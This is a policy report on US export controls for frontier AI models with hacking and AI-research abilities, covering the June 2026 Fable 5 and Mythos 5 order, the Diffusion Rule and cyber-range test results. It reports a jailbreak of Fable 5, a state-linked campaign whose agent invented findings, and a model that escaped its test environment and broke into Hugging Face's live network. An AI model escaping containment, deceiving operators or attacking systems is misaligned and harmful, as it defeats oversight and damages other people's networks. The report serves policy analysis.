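# Export restrictions on AI models that can help build their successors or break into computer systems

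## What export controls are, and the argument for applying them to AI models

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before a sensitive good, program or piece of know-how goes to a foreign country or a foreign person. For 18 days in June 2026 the United States applied them to two commercial AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic had just released. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. Within hours Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as the law professor Alan Rozenshtein explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). The department withdrew the requirement in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*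 (2026).

Two abilities have led governments to consider withholding AI models from other countries. Some frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) can find and exploit flaws in computer systems, and this ability prompted the June order. Some can also do part of the research and engineering that produces better AI models, known in the field as AI R&D automation. Carried far enough, this would lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each model helps build a better one. Whether either ability justifies withholding a model depends partly on what the law can cover and partly on whether withholding it achieves anything.

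### How a control works

The American export control system is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The U.S. Code defines an item as "dual-use" if it has civilian applications and also applications in the military, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction or law enforcement. An item can be a physical good, software or "technology", which includes any information needed to develop, produce or use an item. A model that finds security holes in software is a very clear case of dual use, because it can help programmers fix the holes or help attackers exploit them.

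The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of dual-use items and some military ones under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). According to its guidance to industry, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, and what the recipient will do with it (BIS, 2024). BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, on which each entry has a classification number and a technical description. Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under 3A090, whose description is based on chip performance. Many everyday commercial goods are not on the list and fall into a residual category, EAR99. An exporter that needs a licence applies to BIS, which may grant it. If a new requirement takes effect overnight, exporters without a licence cannot export the item until BIS grants one.

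"Export" has a wider meaning in this law than in ordinary speech. It covers sending an item out of the country by any means, including electronically, and also showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. BIS's *What is a deemed export?* explains that the law treats such a release as an export to the person's country of nationality. A company that gives a controlled chip design to a French engineer in its US office has legally exported it to France. The rule does not apply to citizens, permanent residents, people with certain protected statuses, or basic research of the kind scientists ordinarily publish. For most industries the rule is a matter of paperwork, but AI companies employ many foreign researchers, and the June order covered Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as its customers.

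BIS normally changes its controls by publishing a rule, but it can act much faster by sending a company an is-informed letter, which tells the company that a licence requirement now applies to it. Each letter sets out which items or activities it covers, how to apply for a licence and how BIS will judge applications. A company that ignores the letter faces the same administrative or criminal penalties as for any other breach. In the part of the U.S. Code that deals with emerging technologies, Congress included "informing a person that a license is required" as an example of an interim control. BIS sent such letters to chip companies in 2022, before it published its 7 October rule on sales to China. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) reported that one practitioner objected to the letters because they cover items that can't be found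 on the control list and because BIS does not treat every company equally.

### Handing over a model and letting someone use it

A government that wants to keep a model from a foreign country has to decide what to restrict. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. Once someone has a copy of the weights, nobody can recall it, and anyone who holds a copy and has enough computing power can run the model for any purpose without the company that trained it being able to see how it is used.

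Most customers of American AI companies have only remote access to the models, without the weights. They send a request over the internet, and the company's machines run the model and return an answer. The company can refuse a request, keep a record of it, or close the account. It can also shut down the whole service in an afternoon, as Anthropic did. Remote access therefore lets a foreign user use a model without possessing it, and a government can still have that access cut off later.

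The distinction determines whom a control affects. Rozenshtein thinks weights fit export control best because they are the technology itself. But the weights of a model like Fable 5 stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights alone would not affect foreign customers. It would mainly affect foreign employees, perhaps including some of the researchers who could fix the flaw that worried the government. A narrower control might cover what the model writes. If an answer contains information needed to build a tool for attacking computers, it might count as technology under the EAR. The widest control would cover any use of the running model by a foreigner, whatever the subject, which is how Anthropic read the June letter.

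For years BIS did not consider remote use an export. BIS (2009) advised that a company selling computing capacity over the internet was outside the EAR and did not have to ask its customers' nationality. Lawyers dispute whether the June order could treat remote use as an export.

The same gap exists for chips. A Chinese firm that cannot lawfully buy the best American chips may still rent time on them in somebody else's data centre. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) estimated that the reported rentals were enough to raise China's supply of advanced computing power by at least 60 per cent in 2026. BIS (2026) issued a rule on such arrangements on 15 November. Renting chips differs from using a finished model because the renter can train its own model, with whatever safeguards it likes or none, while a customer of a finished model gets only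 the answers that the owner allows.

### The argument for restriction

The case for withholding a model on grounds of what it can do needs four premises:

1. (Advantage) The model can do something important that other available tools cannot.
2. (Rival's gain) A rival state would gain much from it.
3. (Denial) Withholding the model denies the rival that gain, or delays it.
4. (Cost) The cost to the restricting country and its allies is smaller than the benefit.

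All four conditions have to hold. Restricting a model achieves nothing if a free download can do the same job. If a rival can build an equally capable model within weeks, the restriction delays the rival only by weeks, and someone has to show that the delay outweighs the restriction's drawbacks.

Congress has already adopted something close to these tests, so a government that cannot defend each premise would have trouble justifying controls under its own stated policy. The statement of policy in the U.S. Code allows controls on items that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security. It also states that controls by one country alone are less effective for items "widely available from foreign sources", and that multilateral controls are the most effective kind. Officials must give full consideration to the effect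 on the American economy and keep evaluating the effect on the country's technological leadership. For emerging technologies, they must also consider how far foreign countries have got by themselves, how a control would affect development at home, and whether it would limit the spread of the technology.

### An advantage that compounds and one that works at once

Help with AI research and help with breaking into computers can both be put through this argument, but they support it in different places.

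In an essay on chip exports that appears in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the basic reasoning for restricting models that can help build their successors. Because AI systems may eventually help to make smarter AI systems, he wrote, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Amodei was writing about chips and described this as a possibility, but the reasoning also applies to the models themselves. In its paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic similarly urges the United States and its allies not to make it easier for China to catch up. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories it would like to hold back, which is a reason to scrutinize its argument but not to dismiss it.

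An example with invented numbers shows how a lead could compound. Suppose that laboratories in two countries each make a month's progress every month, and that one country is six months ahead. The leader's newest model then makes its own research 20 per cent faster. After a year the leader has made 14.4 months of progress and the rival 12, so the lead has grown from 6 months to 8.4. If better models in the second year raise the leader's pace to 40 per cent above the rival's, the lead reaches 13.2 months by the end of that year. If the rival could use the same models from the start, and they sped up its research equally, the lead would stay at six months. If the rival made better use of them than the leader did, the lead would shrink. In this example, each month of access matters mainly because it affects progress in later months.

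This picture is incomplete because research needs chips and experiments as well as ideas. A laboratory with an AI assistant may just wait longer for computer time. The rival's gain is also indirect, because a model that speeds up research adds to a country's "military potential" only through the later models it helps build, and only if the country has the chips to train them.

An intelligence service can benefit from a model that helps break into computers in the same week that it gets it. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to spy on roughly thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, and a small number of the break-ins succeeded. The statute provides for this use too, since it lists disrupting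 critical infrastructure among the activities that controls should prevent.

But the advantage is temporary, because a flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone repairs it, and defenders can use the same skill to find it. It therefore matters a great deal who has the better model first. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent identified a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine. Only attackers had known about the flaw, and it was repaired before they could use it.

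Delaying access to a model that can hack by some months could be enough, provided that defenders use the time to find and fix the flaws it would have found. Withholding a model that helps with AI research for the same few months achieves little unless the leader turns its extra progress into a lasting advantage, so the restriction must either hold for much longer or come at a decisive moment. Cutting foreigners off from a research model also loses sales and annoys scientists, while cutting them off from a model that finds flaws leaves those flaws unfixed in allied hospitals and banks. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that a country whose attackers have frontier models while its own defenders have none is in the same position as an underfunded organisation with ageing computers today.

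### The main objections

Critics of the Advantage argument reply that the feared ability is often already publicly available. In June, Anthropic, which had a product to defend, made this reply in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do what the demonstration against Fable 5 had shown.

The trouble with Rival's gain is that a rival can have access to a model and gain little from it. The agent in the 2025 espionage campaign overstated its findings and invented some, so its operators had to check them by hand. A rival short of chips may be unable to act on even the best research advice.

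The objection to Denial has a precedent in encryption. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. The knowledge spread anyway, through academic papers and freely shared software, and by 2000 the government had lifted most of the restrictions. Open-weight models are similarly hard to control because anyone can download their weights. Kimi K3 is one such model, although British and American government testers found it well behind the best closed models at developing attacks.

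The cost objection has two parts, one commercial and one about allies. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, made the commercial argument before frontier models existed. ITIF (2019) argued that exports fund the next round of research at home and take sales away from foreign competitors, who would otherwise spend the money on catching up. The part about allies can be seen in the history of GPS. The United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards kept the power to deny it in a crisis. Europe paid for its own satellite navigation system, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

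## The January 2025 rule on model weights

The United States first put AI model weights on its export control list in January 2025, seventeen months before the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January, days before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned chips. It required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world and set quotas for most countries. BIS never enforced any of the rule, but the part on weights still matters because BIS had to define in writing which models to control, and it did so by the amount of computing used to train them.

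### What the rule covered

BIS created a new entry on the Commerce Control List, 4E091, for the "parameters" of advanced models, meaning any values learned in training. The entry covered models trained with 10^26 or more operations, where an operation is roughly one addition or multiplication. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing the data. Exporters needed a licence to send the weights of these models to any country. The requirement also applied to weights that a foreign company produced abroad, if it trained the model on chips subject to American export law.

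BIS concentrated on weights for several reasons. A thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. Someone who holds the weights can more easily remove the safeguards that developers build into a model. A country without the weights would need thousands of advanced chips, running for months, to produce its own. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation that obtains an advanced model's weights and could then use all of the model's abilities permanently.

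The Bureau of Industry and Security deliberately did not restrict remote access. It presented this as a benefit, since people around the world could use the models while the weights stayed in secure places. It also exempted permanent employees of companies based in the United States or a favoured country from the deemed-export rule, so an American laboratory would not have needed licences for its foreign researchers. Foreign customers and Anthropic's own foreign staff, the two groups that the June 2026 order cut off, would have kept their access under this rule.

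### Favoured and refused countries

BIS named eighteen favoured partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Norway and ten members of the European Union (France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Ireland, Denmark, Sweden and Finland). Companies based in these places or in the United States could receive controlled weights without a licence. They could also keep the weights in a data centre in a third country, as long as it was not Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. In return they had to meet security conditions, such as storing the weights on dedicated machines and limiting how fast data could leave those machines.

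For companies based anywhere else, BIS would presume that it should refuse a licence. The refused group included China, which the law firm King & Spalding named among the countries of concern in King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. It also included companies from India, Israel, Switzerland and 17 of the European Union's 27 members, Poland among them. (In its introduction to the rule, BIS wrote that it would presume denial for every application. The binding text was narrower and applied the presumption only to users based outside the listed countries.)

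BIS treated countries like Poland much better than China on chips, giving them a quota and a route to larger purchases, but only slightly better on weights. An American company could have stored a controlled model in Warsaw but not in Shanghai, while a Polish company that wanted its own copy faced the same presumption of denial as a Chinese one. BIS justified this by the risk of diversion, since a single leak could spread the weights everywhere. That worry is reasonable, but it is hard to see why the risk should be so much greater in Poland than in Spain.

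### Open-weight models

BIS did not control open-weight models. It knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best ones weaker than the best closed models. It also thought their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. Small research groups use them to study safety and work on defences against cyberattacks, and small companies have built leading translation tools on them. A company could also train an open model further and keep the result private. The new model would stay outside the control if the company added no more than 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

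Under the exemption, a developer with a model above the threshold could have posted the weights on the internet for everyone, including the Chinese military, without a licence. Giving the same weights to a single company in India would have required a licence, which BIS would probably have refused. BIS promised to keep monitoring the risks of open models. Its reasons for exempting them were based on the models of January 2025 and might not have held for a much stronger open model.

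BIS also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, even if its developer had used more than 10^26 operations. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a better one was free to download. The Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute (later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI) would judge which models qualified, using an average of common benchmarks. The exemption applied the foreign-availability test to AI, and it is probably the most sensible part of the rule. The control would have narrowed whenever anyone, including a Chinese laboratory, released a better open model.

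However, an average of common benchmarks is a poor guide to whether a model can help build its successors or break into computer systems. A closed model that was mediocre overall but outstanding at finding security flaws might have escaped the controls under this test.

### Cyber operations and AI research

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) mentioned cyber operations several times in its reasons for the rule, mostly in lists of possible harms. It cited the American intelligence agencies' 2024 threat assessment for the view that AI models could "support powerful offensive cyber operations". The same list included military and intelligence uses, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance. BIS also included cyber weapons among the dangerous tasks that developers' safeguards are meant to block. Its most specific statement on the subject was that someone with direct access to the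 weights might "develop AI agents capable of conducting advanced cyberattacks". BIS offered no measurement of any model's hacking ability and set no test for it. It gave more detail on chemical and biological weapons, describing a model that helps non-experts by supplying protocols and troubleshooting advice.

None of the reasons BIS gave for the rule concerned models doing AI research. BIS worried that rivals would use American chips to develop frontier models of their own. It also wanted to preserve a lead. The largest quotas open to approved data-centre companies from outside the favoured group allowed them clusters of chips about 12 months, "or one generation", behind what the most advanced models would need. Its reasons did not include the possibility that a model could lengthen the lead by speeding up research on the next one.

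This omission fits with the decision to leave remote access open, since a foreign laboratory that wants a model's help with research does not need the weights. The rule also would not have stopped the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, because the attackers were customers using the company's coding agent. A control on weights only keeps a rival from possessing a model, while the arguments about hacking and AI research are mainly about a rival getting the model's help.

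### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

Together with technical experts from across the government, BIS concluded that the number of operations used in training is a "reasonable proxy" for how well a model performs. It pointed to research showing that performance depends largely on the number of parameters, the amount of training data and the amount of computing. Researchers broadly agree that, for a fixed design, more computing goes with better performance, though they disagree about whether to use a given amount of computing for a larger model or for more data.

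Compute is also a practical basis for licensing because developers of advanced models set a compute budget before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a model will need a licence. A compute threshold therefore helps meet the Export Control Reform Act's standard of "transparent, predictable, and timely" rules.

BIS based the threshold of 10^26 training operations on the state of the field in January 2025. Models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so BIS thought that controlling them would achieve nothing. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with around 10^26 operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. China's draft controls of October 2026 use the same threshold.

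The usual way to estimate training compute is:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce the model's output, one multiplication and one addition. It then performs about four more to work out how each parameter should change, which makes six. Take a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) and 17 trillion training tokens (1.7 × 10^13):

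6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26

This model is just over the threshold. If it had been trained on 16 trillion tokens, the total would have been 9.6 × 10^25 and the developer could have exported the weights freely, although users would probably not notice any difference between the two models. A model with half the parameters and twice the tokens has the same total as the first model. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the total, so a model's advertised size is not enough to determine whether it is over the threshold.

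Any fixed threshold produces close cases like these. A more serious problem is that the relation between compute and ability changes over time. The Bureau of Industry and Security explicitly limited its claim about compute and performance to a fixed design, and designs improve. It acknowledged this when it said that closed models were ahead of open ones because their developers had private algorithmic advances that got more ability out of the same compute.

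Suppose, to use invented figures, that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that needed 10^26 operations in January 2025, the rule's threshold, would need only 2.5 × 10^25 by January 2027. A developer could then send the weights abroad without a licence, even though the model had the ability that had worried BIS. The rule automatically released models from control as open ones improved, but BIS would have had to amend it to cover more efficient models below the threshold. BIS did write that better measures might appear and that it would consider them.

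A compute threshold also applies regardless of which abilities a model has. One of the dangerous models that BIS described was trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences. A specialised model like that might need far fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and so might one built only to find flaws in software. A general model above the threshold would have needed a licence even if it was bad at chemistry, biology and finding software flaws.

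The alternative is to test what a model can do. The June 2026 order came closer to this, since it followed a demonstration against one particular model. But nobody can test a model before it exists, the result depends on how hard the testers try, and a company may learn that it needs a licence only after it has paid for training. Compute is probably more useful for choosing which models to test than for deciding which ones to withhold. An official would learn more about a model's hacking ability from a week of testing than from the number of operations used to train it.

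### The repeal

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May the Commerce Department, by then under President Trump, announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its staff not to enforce it. The department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". It also complained that the rule had downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status", according to Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions and export risks.

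The announcement did not repeal the rule. Commerce published two versions of it, writing in one that it had "announced" a rescission and in the other that it had "initiated" one. The difference caused some confusion. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent and dated 23 May, stated that BIS had rescinded the rule the week before and that the rule was to go into effect on 15 May. The rule had already been in effect since January, and it remained in the Code of Federal Regulations for another eighteen months.

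Formal repeal took several attempts. BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS had earlier described that rule as rescinding portions of the Diffusion Rule. In its plan for 2026, BIS then promised a formal rescission by the end of the fiscal year, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). BIS had not issued one when the fiscal year ended on 30 September.

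Meanwhile, Senator Elizabeth Warren had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 announcement was a rule that Congress had a right to review. Commerce replied that it had only begun the repeal. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, GAO agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final and that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the blanket decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule counted as a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. So when Commerce acted against Fable 5 a month later, its regulations still contained a control on the weights of the most advanced models, though it had told its staff not to enforce it.

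The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) repealed the Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule mainly about renting American chips from abroad. The new rule took effect on publication, which was scheduled for 19 November 2026. BIS confirmed in it that the Diffusion Rule had "never been enforced".

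## Claude Mythos and the evidence that models can break into computer systems

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public because tests had shown that the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. BIS had issued the Diffusion Rule fifteen months earlier without measuring any model's hacking ability.

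Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead, under a programme it described in *Project Glasswing* (2026). The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners were to look for and repair flaws in their own systems and in shared open-source code. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. It hoped to sell models of this class widely once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous outputs. About two months later it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within days a disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 (a way round its safeguards) led to the June order.

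### Anthropic's own findings

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw, such as to take control of a machine. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a large improvement in both skills. It wrote that in a few weeks the model had found thousands of flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that it had found nearly all of them without human steering.

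Anthropic described three cases in which the maintainers had already fixed the flaws. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to go from an ordinary user's account to complete control of the machine.

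These cases are good evidence because the repairs are public and anyone can check them. The claim of thousands of flaws was harder to judge in April. For many of the flaws that had not yet been repaired, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint that would let it prove later what it had known. This was responsible, but outsiders had to trust Anthropic's total even though the company had a commercial interest in the model.

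The benchmark scores that Anthropic published are weaker evidence. CyberGym tests whether a model can turn descriptions of 1,507 old flaws into code that crashes the affected programs. Mythos Preview scored 83.1 per cent, against 66.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model, according to DataNorth's *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity*. But the research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), used an updated score of 74 per cent for Opus 4.6, which cuts the gap from about 16 points to 9. Epoch AI also suspected that the best models were already close to the highest score achievable on the test, partly because the instructions do not make clear that a model must use only the described flaw.

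### A clear gain in exploiting flaws, an unclear one in finding them

Epoch AI reviewed all the public evidence it could find and treated the two skills separately. For exploits, it combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared each model with the straight-line trend in scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. On the old trend, no model would have reached its level until around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some sceptics thought just as good, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Part of that dispute arose because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, while the Glasswing partners had a much stronger one.

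Epoch AI had no good test of how well models find flaws, so it counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations had publicly recorded. The count was 142 per cent above its 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Among companies in the programme, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought the model was as good as elite security researchers. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks.

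Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free use, and anyone who searches much harder will find more flaws, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same ones. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a known flaw is much easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

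The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library for transferring data, had reportedly run several AI scanners on it before they got access to Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. The test covers only one project, where other tools had already found the easier flaws, but it is the closest thing to a fair comparison with those tools, and it doesn't show a large improvement.

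Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them probably lay in fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws matter. This complicates Anthropic's hopeful account of the model, because the best-documented gain is in exploitation, which attackers need more than defenders do. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, though a working exploit also helps them by proving that a suspected flaw is real, which saves time on checking.

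### Whole attacks on simulated networks

Breaking into a company takes many steps, and writing an exploit is only one of them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures whether a model can carry out the whole sequence on a simulated network, known as a cyber range. Its first range simulating a company network, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours to finish them.

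AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an industrial control system. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version later finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones.

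GPT-5.5 soon became the second model, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos, to finish one of the ranges, and AISI took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models, as Digital Watch reported in *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

The Last Ones was an easy target in one important respect: its designers had put a route to full control into it. AISI spent the next months on harder ranges, and on 1 December it published the results from the hardest, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on the subject, reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra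 ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gave the results in detail:

| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

No human helped the models. They ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 74 per cent, but the difference from a model that failed every time is clear.

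Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, so the results are weaker evidence about the opening stage of a break-in than about later stages.

### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI also said that the results supported the "Critical" cyber rating that OpenAI gives both Astra models. The rating comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a company policy for handling dangerous abilities. OpenAI stated the current threshold in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and a model can reach it in either of two ways:

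- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, and write working exploits for them, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, when someone gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High", one level below Critical. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of its weights. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard that can apply well before anyone has demonstrated the ability.

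The rating has no legal force and does not keep a model off the market. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with this rating in November and relies on safeguards for the public versions. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for hacking help in the company's own jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though an attacker can try more than once.

The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra separately and concluded that attackers could use it to do meaningful harm to real systems. But it wrote in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that it found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Zero Energy follows many of the best practices in cyber defence, and AISI reasonably calls it hardened. Irregular's and AISI's findings are compatible if Irregular's hardest targets were better defended than AISI's, and in that case the rating depends on how OpenAI defines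 "hardened".

### From a simulated network to a real one

A government deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know what the model would do to a real ministry or power company whose staff are watching for attacks. In April, AISI warned against drawing strong conclusions from its ranges, which had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. In a real company, security staff would have had a median of 15 hours to detect and remove GPT-6.2 Astra.

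Irregular's results suggest that this matters a good deal. In its tests of single skills, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every simulated network attack, against 94 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and in every test of finding and exploiting flaws, against 85 per cent. The two models were about level on evading detection, at 52 and 51 per cent. Stealth therefore probably doesn't explain why GPT-6 Astra always solved the Zero Energy range when GPT-5.6 Sol never did, yet stealth is what an intruder needs most against an alert defender.

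The model that AISI tested lacked safeguards, so it is close to what a spy agency could hope to get by stealing the weights. A foreign customer with remote access gets a model with safeguards. Zero Energy therefore supports protecting the weights much more directly than it supports cutting off foreign customers, because the case for cutting them off depends on how well the safeguards hold.

But many real networks are worse protected than Zero Energy. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests. In most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The best-known case, in July, was more sophisticated. A model found new flaws, escaped from its test environment and broke into the live network of Hugging Face, a company that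 hosts AI models. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), the contractor Booz Allen regarded the case as proof that a model could complete an entire attack in the real world.

The evidence proves that models can break into computer systems. It doesn't show how often a model would succeed against a target that a spy had chosen for its secrets, because a model that gets out of a test will tend to end up in weakly defended systems.

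Booz Allen also tested models in an isolated laboratory with physical industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios and reached the control network just over 16 minutes after breaching the outer defences. These results deserve some caution because the company uses its research to call for more American spending on cyber offence and defence.

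Another check is whether attacks have increased. On 3 November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of flaws companies were finding. Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. This is less at odds with the experts' observation than it seems, because the AI-assisted attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, not new ones. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC attributed the rise largely to freely available hacking software, combined with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

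The attackers that the NCSC described did not need anything like Mythos Preview, which weakens the case for restriction. A control on the best American models might have hindered the attackers who bought resold access, but not those who had downloaded their model. The strongest models may still matter for attacks on the well-defended targets that states care about, where ordinary criminals seldom succeed.

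### Evidence that states want these tools

The best-documented case of a state using a frontier model to hack is still the campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* treats it as the first publicly known state-backed operation in which a frontier model did most of the work. The group, which Anthropic called GTG-1002, targeted organizations including major technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic attributed the campaign to the Chinese state, but this is an assessment by the company whose product the group misused, not a finding by a court or government. The group used an American company's product when it could presumably have used a Chinese model. Perhaps it thought the American model was better, found it convenient, or wanted to hide among ordinary customers.

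The evidence for a second case is weaker. According to Booz Allen, by mid-August 2026 suspected Chinese state hackers had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country that it did not name. Both the hackers' identity and what they did are uncertain.

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. The Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has worked with Anthropic on a system that uses Claude to replicate complex attacks quickly and cheaply, so that defenders can practise against them. The laboratory hopes eventually to make the tool open source, according to AFCEA's *AI Reinvents Complex Cyber Attack Replication for Critical Infrastructure Protection*. Booz Allen wants the United States to achieve what it calls "cyber overmatch", a lasting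 superiority over its rivals.

This evidence partly supports the premise that a rival would gain from a model. It shows that states want such tools and that at least one group has used them. How much they gained is less clear, because few of the 2025 break-ins succeeded.

### A head start for defenders

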